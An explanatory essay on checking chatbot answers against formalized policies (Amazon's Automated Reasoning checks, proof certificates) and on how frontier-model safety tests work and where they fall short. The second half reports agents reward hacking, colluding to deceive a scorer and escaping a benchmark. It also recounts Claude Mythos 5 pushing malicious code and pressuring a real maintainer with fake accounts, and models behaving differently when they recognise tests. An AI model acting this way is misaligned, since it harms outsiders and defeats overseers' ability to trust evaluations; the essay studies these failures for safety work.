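A written policy determines the answers to many questions people ask a company's chatbot, such as who qualifies for leave or when a passenger gets a refund. If software could translate both the policy and the chatbot's answer into logic, it could check the answer against the policy by calculation. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that attempts this. It uses language models to translate the text and a solver, a program for logical problems, to check the result. Amazon's documentation, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, describes the checking step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors.

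### From a handbook to rules

Suppose a staff handbook gives parental leave to full-time employees with more than twelve months of service. The team behind the service, An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it converts such a document. It splits the text into passages, and a language model writes variables and rules for each one. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. For the handbook, the result should look like this:

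```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
(=> (and isFullTime (<= tenureMonths 12)) (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
```

The arrow means "if … then", and each operator comes before the things it applies to. The second rule is easy to forget because people who read that employees with more than twelve months qualify will assume that the others don't. In logic, the first rule leaves that open.

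A full-time employee with ten months of service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies, "Yes, you are eligible." A model translates this exchange into two facts, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 10`, and one claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`.

### What the solver does

A satisfiability solver takes a list of conditions and either finds values of the variables that meet all of them or proves that there are none. A hundred yes-or-no variables have about 10³⁰ combinations, so the solver can't try each one. It fixes one value at a time and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it rules out every combination that contains the choices responsible. The solver in Amazon's service also handles arithmetic, such as comparing a length of service with 12.

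To check a claim, the solver has to settle whether the rules and facts can all hold with the claim true, and whether they can all hold with it false. The service's main verdicts correspond to the four possible results:

| Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | Valid: the claim follows from the rules |
| no | yes | Invalid: the claim contradicts the rules |
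| yes | yes | Satisfiable: the rules and facts don't settle it |
| no | no | Impossible: the facts and rules conflict |

For the employee with ten months, the second rule makes `eligibleForParentalLeave` false, so the claim can't be true and the verdict is "invalid". Without the second rule, the verdict would only be "satisfiable". For an employee with 18 months, it would be "valid". The service checks for contradictions before it returns "valid", because any claim follows from contradictory statements.

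Solvers are good at finding combinations that people and models miss. In an example from An and colleagues, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, and every discount carries a $10 fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price in credits that cost 60 cents per dollar, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this isn't enough for a ticket. The ticket costs $35.75 without credits but $35.34 with 15 credits, so the chatbot is wrong. The solver found this case, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both classified the chatbot's answer as correct, on the assumption that the smaller discount outweighed the savings from credits.

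Even in this example, the verdict depends on how the rules were translated into logic. The logical rules apply the tax to what the visitor actually spends. If the park instead taxes the price before credits, the visitor needs about $35.94 and the chatbot was right.

### A correct proof from a wrong fact

Suppose the employee instead writes, "I've been here ten months, after fourteen months as a contractor." The handbook counts only time as an employee, but the model adds the two periods and writes `tenureMonths = 24`. The solver then proves that the employee is eligible, and the service returns "valid" along with the rule that supports it. Every logical step is correct, but the proof assumes 24 months of service, and the employee, who has only ten, has no right to the leave.

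Mistranslations can also block correct answers. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes how "2 years" can become `tenureMonths = 2` instead of 24. The remedy is to state in the variable's description that the model should convert years to months. The rules themselves can also be wrong. In one repair on the same page, the source document requires "12+ months" but the corrected rule requires more than 12, so an employee with exactly 12 months would not qualify.

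The model may also leave part of a text untranslated, and the verdict doesn't cover that part. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might call this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

To catch mistranslations, the service has three models translate each exchange separately. Each translation amounts to a statement of the form "if these facts hold, the claim holds". The solver counts how many translations imply the same statement, so differences in wording don't matter. By default, the service reports the translation as ambiguous unless all three agree. If one model wrote 10 months and the other two wrote 24, the service would report the contractor's case as ambiguous and stop. If all three added the periods together, the service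 would report full confidence.

### What the 99% counts

When Amazon launched the service, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) didn't define the accuracy in its title. The research paper reports a figure of this size and does define it. An and colleagues tested 563 pairs of questions and answers about policy documents, three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. The service approved 10 wrong answers, and they calculate

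$$1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all decisions}} = 1 - \frac{10}{1689} = 99.4\%.$$

They call this figure "soundness", but a method sound in the usual sense would have approved none of the ten, and a service could score 100% by approving nothing.

The table compares versions of the service with a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that read the policy itself. The test contained 1,131 decisions about correct answers and 558 about answers that should not pass.

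| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | "Soundness" | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Three translations, two agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Judge model, three runs agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% |

At the strictest setting, the service approved only 15% of the correct answers, and about one approval in 18 was wrong. Its accuracy, the share of decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The other 962 decisions about correct answers include outright rejections, ambiguous translations and undetermined claims, which the paper's main results don't separate.

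An and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a company with thousands of chats a day wants to know how often a request will get a wrong approval. That is reasonable, but the figure depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. In the test, a third of the answers were wrong. If only a tenth were wrong and the service otherwise performed the same, about 1.3% of the service's approvals would be wrong instead of 5.6%.

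Requiring the three models to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals. If the models made mistakes independently, it should have removed nearly all of those caused by mistranslated answers. The models may share misreadings, and some of the errors may lie in the rules, which nobody had reviewed in this test and which translating the answer more times can't fix. In a separate article, AWS writes that the method "never asserts something it cannot prove". This is true even of the ten remaining wrong approvals, since the solver had a proof for each.

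The advantage over the judge model is smaller than the headline result suggests. The judge approved three times as many wrong answers but also twice as many correct ones, so a similar share of each method's approvals were right. The test may also favour one method in a way that wouldn't carry over to real chats, because the researchers made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or changing a yes to a no. They acknowledge that real models may make different mistakes.

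When an answer fails the check, the service returns either the rules involved or two scenarios, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. A model can use this to revise the answer. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. However, repeated attempts also give a bad answer more chances to pass. Another test included 14 questions that the source document didn't answer. After up to ten revisions, the service had approved an answer to one of them. A judge model had approved answers to nine when three runs had to agree, and a single judge had approved answers to all 14.

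### Somebody has to decide what the policy means

The researchers also had people spend several hours correcting the rules that the service had extracted from Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions later. The service had turned both the denial and the exceptions into absolute rules, which conflicted when a passenger was denied boarding. A human reader knows that the exception takes priority. In formal logic, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* explains, all rules apply at once, so somebody has to write the exception into the general rule.

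After the corrections, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 wrong answers, down from two. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if the 18 wrong answers had been a random sample, the true wrong-approval rate could still be as high as 15% by the Clopper–Pearson bound. The team had also used some of the test questions while making the corrections.

Some problems had no technical answer. For example, the policy says that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but doesn't make clear whether this includes people who waited and flew anyway. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in the first version of the paper, point out that only people with authority over the policy can settle such questions. Translating the policy into logic forces the company to choose a reading, which is useful even if it never deploys the checker.

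Ambiguity also affects the data used to test translation. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) compares several models' translations of requirements into a logic for the order of events. Before testing, the researchers removed 48% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. For driving law, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary, as in Amazon's example of the doctor's note.

### Solvers, tests, judges and physicians

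If the rules are already in a precise form, they don't need to be translated from free text, and a solver can check them directly. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a study by employees of the American health-care organisation Waymark, used 832 artificial sets of clinical rules, each with a safety requirement. In 612 of them, some combination of inputs or events violated the requirement. For example, one set blocks a dangerous drug for patients on blood thinners, but a higher-priority rule allows it.

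| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Seconds per rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Judge model, GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Judge model, Qwen3-8B | 602 | 11 | 30.2 |

Random tests missed violations that arose only from an unusual combination of events, such as a patient's need for housing support disappearing from the record after a particular series of visits. Three physicians reviewed 30 of the 832 rule sets and, by majority verdict, found 16 of the 20 violations in that sample. The solver and the judge model found all 20, and random tests found 18. The physicians often disagreed, and they had to trace artificial rules without tools, which is not how they normally practise.

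GPT-5.5 matched the solver on every violation, so the study doesn't show that solvers detect more violations than the best judge models. But the solver costs far less to run, and its "safe" verdicts come with a proof that covers every input. The rule sets were small enough, though, that a tester could have found all 612 violations without a solver, by trying every input or exploring every reachable state, as the researchers did to establish the right answers. Hospital rules with continuous doses and times would be harder to check this way and could also take a solver much longer.

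The researchers encoded parts of three published guidelines. The solver proved the faithful versions safe and found the transcription errors the researchers had planted, such as a missing blood-count criterion that would have sent home a 22-day-old baby with a fever. The solver's software also needed checking, because an early version reported a rule set as safe whenever the solver ran out of time. For text in ordinary language, the study supports the second half of Amazon's method, checking with a solver, but provides no evidence about the first, because nobody tested whether a language model could produce the faithful versions from the guideline text.

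### Where the proof begins

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, explicitly separates what a system takes on trust, including the language model, from what it proves. Once the model's output has a definite structure, such as a list of claims with sources, the proof checker Lean can verify calculations about it and issue a certificate. Lean might prove that sources support exactly 82.3% of an answer by weight, but this doesn't prove that the answer is true or that the model correctly judged which source supports which claim.

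The certificates state their assumptions, five of which remain even in a finished system: that rewordings keep their meaning, that the model has split an answer into the right claims, that it has judged correctly whether sources support or contradict those claims, that its confidence in each reasoning step is right, and that the samples are independent and come from the same source. Any of these may be false, but because they are stated, an auditor can test each one separately.

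In one experiment, an agent proposed actions on computer files, and Lean approved only those that met a list of written conditions. The system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had inserted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands, but the target was 95%. It blocked no legitimate actions. The remaining third of the unsafe actions got through because the written conditions didn't cover them, not because the proofs were faulty.

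Koomullil recommends moving the boundary as close to the raw input as possible. For parental leave, the employer could take the length of service from the payroll system instead of the employee's message, and use constrained decoding to put the chatbot's decision in a fixed format. The contractor's fourteen months would then not need translating. The employer would still have to trust the payroll record and the rules.

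### Which answers suit a solver

The method works best when a few recorded facts and explicit limits determine the answer, as with eligibility or whether an employee may open a file. If a leaflet limits a medicine to 4 grams a day, a solver can reject advice to take two 500-milligram tablets every four hours, which adds up to 6 grams a day. The limit doesn't settle whether the patient should take the medicine at all, which is a medical judgement.

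In the insurer's letter denying a claim, a solver can check the deadline for an appeal and whether an exclusion applies to the recorded facts, but not whether the letter is kind or its argument persuasive. A developer could add a variable called `isCourteous`, but the translating model would set its value and the solver would use that value without checking it. Koomullil likewise excludes creative writing and open-ended generation from the certificates' intended uses.

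Applying written rules often requires judgement. For example, if a policy covers theft only when the owner took "reasonable care" but doesn't define the term, somebody has to decide whether leaving a window open was unreasonable before the solver can work out what follows.

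## Safety test suites for frontier models: what passing them shows

Written rules about leave or refunds specify the facts that decide a case, but an AI agent that works for hours with real tools can do harm in ways that no list of rules covers. Companies and governments therefore test frontier models, the most capable at any given time, by building situations in which an agent could misbehave and counting how often it does.

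### Counting cheats

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, on subjects from help with chemical weapons to flattery. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which is known as "reward hacking". A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in models' training data.

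*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space on storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

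These are some of the results for the 20 models tested:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Some scenarios probably have several variants, because one variant each would give 125 runs per model, and 4.1% isn't a whole number of runs out of 125. With 125 runs, 0.8% would be a single run. The samples are small either way, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

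The results support comparing the models on these scenarios. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but the order of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon could easily change if the test were repeated. Because these rates are averages, the cheating may be concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%.

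The score doesn't put an upper bound on how often the model cheats outside the test. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios and didn't draw them at random from a defined source, so a Lumos-style confidence bound doesn't apply. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of everything companies ask of agents, a model that never cheated in any of them could still cheat in up to 11% of all such scenarios.

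The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Some of the tracker's figures describe a single attempt, so they understate the risk when attackers can try again. In a public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 230 attempts if the attempts were independent. They aren't really independent, since only 1,179 of the contestants broke any model, and a skilled attacker would presumably need fewer attempts.

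### The same model under other conditions

How often models cheat can depend heavily on the prompt. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a suite of hacking exercises, under three prompts, and audited all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, so only 26.1% of runs were honest solutions. Earlier audits of results on the same suite reported far less cheating, 0.3% of logs in one and 3.4% of successful runs in another, so the measured rate also depends on how closely auditors examine the runs.

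The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the models' propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed by cheating, and the added instructions made four models cheat more often.

Whether a model cheats can also depend on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect persisted when agents moved to a new problem with an empty record. There, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had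 earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A test of single agents would miss this. A company that deploys a model in teams needs to test the team. Faisal reports a real case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages about ways to deceive its scorer. OpenAI agents in that test also broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

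### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, also had an incident that month, while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a small practice network and retrieve protected data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then its usual practice, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

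In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no resulting harm. An error in the instructions may have contributed to the model's behavior. According to Anthropic, the instructions ruled out the intended route into the network, which made the exercise very hard or impossible to solve within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

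During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it attacked them only because it misunderstood the situation, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the run (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results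 of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model each edited summary and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it went on attacking just as often as before. With all 16 additions, it did so in every one of the 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25. (The count includes preparations for an attack, and an operator would normally put such an order in the instructions rather than in a summary.)

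Of the six other models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answer and conduct was clear in three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

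#### Two explanations

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed the task to continue. They collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. When asked whether the maintainer was simulated, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake world, although 2026 was the actual year. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, but carelessness alone should have produced some for the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

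Another possibility is that safety training affects answers to direct questions more than conduct in long, difficult tasks. The two explanations are compatible. The researchers couldn't settle the matter because they had no details of how Anthropic trained the model. They also relied on the model's written reasoning and its answers, which may not reflect how it chose its actions.

Whatever the explanation, a test that asks a model whether an action would be wrong measures only its answers, and these replays are strong evidence that a model can answer such questions well and still behave badly. Asking a model afterwards what it did is also unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an earlier AISI test cheated on cyber tasks and most would not admit it when asked. Checking the model's reasoning with a judge model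 can fail too, because the judge may accept a bad justification. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed the problem in a similar incident for this reason.

### Two ways to score zero

AISI also tested whether the behaviour was limited to one exercise. It built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which an agent could attack an outsider, and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code.

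| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful |
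| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but the last column suggests they got it for different reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack wouldn't work, so the model might behave worse where attacking is easier. The 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs hit the limit on text length before they finished.

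Only two models in this table also appear in the selection from Gray Swan's results above. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs there and tried to deliver malicious code in 1% here; for Claude Opus 5.5, the figures are 4.1% and 0%. The newer model did better on both, but nobody could have calculated the malicious-code rates from the cheating rates. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. This view has some support from research that Anthropic published in August 2026, cited by Faisal, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A high cheating rate therefore gives much more reason for worry than a low one gives for reassurance.

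### When a model recognises the test

A test result is harder to interpret if the model recognises the test. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of recognition. A model may conclude that its surroundings are simulated and its actions can't hurt anyone, and so behave worse than it would in reality. The test then exaggerates the danger. If the model instead concludes that it is being tested for good behaviour, it may behave better than usual and look safer than it is.

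In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs in AISI's test, its reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. This test therefore can't establish whether GPT-6 Astra would attack in 32% of comparable situations that it took to be real. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of the replays for the same reason.

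The other kind of recognition makes it harder to judge how much Anthropic's models have improved. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often but recognised the test far more often, so they may be better behaved, better at noticing tests, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues decline to attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment, which seems right.

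Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real work. It will misbehave in 2% of test runs, but in 10% of its actual work if it treats all of that work as real. The tester can't correct the 2% figure without knowing how often the model recognised the test, and the model's written reasoning may not mention this every time.

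Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real situations as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models referred to being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal work traffic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude gained access to real companies' systems. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no other cases as serious.

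A remark in a model's reasoning that "this is only a simulation" is therefore weak evidence that the scenario is simulated, and AISI advises testers not to dismiss bad conduct because of such a remark. A failure is still informative if the model suspected a test, but a pass is less so, which is another reason to heed Dijkstra's warning about testing.

### How much a tester can miss

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) works out how badly a black-box test, which looks only at inputs and outputs, can mislead when the trigger for bad behaviour is rare in testing but common in use. The trigger needn't involve the model recognising that it is being tested. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested almost entirely in dry weather and sold to someone who lives where it snows.

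Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a random test contains the trigger. A tester needs about $m = \ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ independent tests to keep the chance of missing the trigger below $\eta$, by the same arithmetic as in the Lumos table. If the trigger appears in one test in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 tests to keep that chance below 5%.

Srivastava also asks how wrong an estimate of the risk in use can be. Let $\delta$ be the probability of the trigger in actual use, and let $L$, between 0 and 1, be how much more harmful triggered answers are than ordinary ones. Then for any method of estimating the risk from the tests, there is a model for which

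$$\text{average error} \ge \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Here $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is the chance that all $m$ tests miss the trigger. The proof compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except when the trigger appears. Suppose the trigger appears in one test in 100,000 but in a tenth of actual use, where it always causes the greatest possible harm. After 10,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that none has contained it. The two models have then given the same answers, although the risk is 0 for one and 10% for the other, so any estimate based on those answers must be wrong for at least one. By the formula, the average error is at least 2.3 percentage points. After 300,000 tests, this minimum falls to about 0.1 points.

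Srivastava proves that choosing each question in light of earlier answers doesn't help a tester find triggers scattered at random among the possible inputs. But in that construction the triggers are as rare in use as in testing, so the guaranteed error is tiny, around two in a million with the numbers above. To make triggers common in use but still impossible to find in testing, Srivastava must also assume that whoever controls the model's surroundings holds a cryptographic secret that produces the trigger, and that the tester has no way to compute matching inputs.

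#### Do real models behave like this?

These worst-case theorems show that there are models no feasible black-box test would expose, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce one. The main bound applies only if the dangerous model matches the safe one perfectly whenever the trigger is absent. Nobody has shown that a deployed frontier model does this, and the incidents of 2026 look quite different. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in most of AISI's runs, so 500 runs were more than enough to detect the behavior.

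The theorems also assume that the tester knows nothing about actual use. A company can often build tests from real requests, collected with its customers' permission. This makes the trigger about as common in testing as in use, which largely removes the problem. The problem returns when use changes, or when the trigger is something copied requests can't reproduce, such as a sign that the work is real. A model that recognised tests perfectly would fit Srivastava's assumptions well. In AISI's figures, recognition is becoming more common but is still far from perfect in most models.

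### Looking inside the model

If the tester has access to a model's internal activations, they can train a probe, a small program that reads them and guesses whether the trigger is active. Suppose the probe flags a share $s$ of triggered inputs and correctly clears a share $c$ of the others. If it flags a share $q$ of all inputs in actual use, then the share that is really triggered is

$$p = \frac{q-(1-c)}{s+c-1}.$$

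If a probe is right 90% of the time in both cases and flags 12% of inputs, $p$ is 2.5%. Most of the flags are false alarms, which the formula corrects for. Unlike an output test, the probe can detect the triggered state even when the answer looks harmless.

The result assumes that the tester knows exactly how accurate the probe is. If the probe correctly clears 88% of ordinary inputs instead of 90%, the same 12% flag rate implies that no inputs are triggered. Accuracy on triggered inputs is even harder to measure, because that requires examples of behaviour the tester hasn't found yet. Researchers can plant a trigger in a model and test the probe on it, but a natural trigger might be represented differently inside the model.

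Srivastava goes on to combine the probe with measurements of harm, and gives a number of samples that should be enough to estimate the overall risk to within $r$:

$$m \ge \frac{18}{(s+c-1)^2\, r^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}.$$

For the 90% probe, a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 62,000 samples. However, the derivation contains a mistake: the formula that corrects the harm measurements for the probe's errors leaves out how often the probe flags an input. If 10% of inputs in use are triggered and only those cause harm, the true risk is 10%, but the published estimate converges to 1.2% as the tester collects more samples.

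The calculation of $p$ is unaffected. But both results also require inputs from actual use, and a tester who has those could run the model on them and score the answers. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result that Srivastava's proof relies on, gives the same precision with 738 inputs. Probes are therefore most useful where the checker can't recognise a bad answer from the text alone, or for monitoring a model in use.

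### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes replacing this kind of sampling with proof. The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world outside it. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

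Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir, and the water must never rise above 40 metres. In the world model, the level rises by at most half a metre an hour with the gates closed and falls when they are open. The verifier accepts only plans that open the gates whenever the water is above 39 metres at an hourly check. If the level is 39 metres or less at one check, it can be at most 39.5 at the next, when the gates open if it is above 39. The water therefore never reaches 40 metres under any plan the verifier accepts, regardless of who or what wrote the plan.

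The proof is only as good as its description of the reservoir, which may not account for a jammed gate or a landslide that raises the water by two metres in a minute. The machine-checked software in the earlier section also depends on a model, but that model describes a processor, which engineers built to follow exact rules, unlike the weather.

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* mainly argues that mathematical models of the physical world yield estimates, not the strong proofs that guaranteed safe AI is supposed to deliver. Structural engineers, for example, use models of bridges and buildings to estimate forces and tolerances. The more ambitious the specification, the wider the gap between the model and the world. "The water stays below 40 metres" needs a model of a reservoir, while "this agent harms nobody" would need a model of everyone the agent might affect,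 including how a maintainer reacts to pressure from fake accounts. Even chip designers, who deal only in ones and zeros and have good reason to make their designs easy to check, could formally verify only parts of them when Dickson's essay appeared.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved. Limits such as Rice's theorem needn't prevent this, because engineers can choose to build only programs that a verifier can handle. He also expected the need for proofs to grow as attackers became more powerful, and he expected AI systems to become much better at the mathematics. He agreed that replacing today's technology would be very hard.

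Events have since supported Omohundro on the mathematics, as AI systems now write correct proofs about software in quantities that nobody could have produced in 2024. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't make a world model more accurate, so Dickson's objection still applies to any specification about people or open surroundings. A partial answer is to include the uncertainty in the model. ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024), from the British research-funding agency whose Safeguarded AI programme pursues similar ideas, cites work on controllers for systems whose exact probabilities are unknown. For the reservoir, the verifier could require a plan to be safe for any inflow within a wide range. The guarantee would then hold even if the inflow estimate was wrong, as long as the true inflow was within that range, but it would still fail for an event that nobody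 thought to include.

The approach is most promising where the specification doesn't have to describe the outside world. In the incidents at AISI and Anthropic, the models did damage, or could have, because their test environments were connected to the internet. "No message leaves this network" is a precise property of software and equipment, and proving it doesn't require predicting how a model or a maintainer will behave. AISI (2026) similarly concluded after its investigation that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An agent that can't send messages is safe to test but of little use to most customers. If an agent has access to email and the web, somebody still has to decide which messages it may send, because a proof about the network can't determine that.
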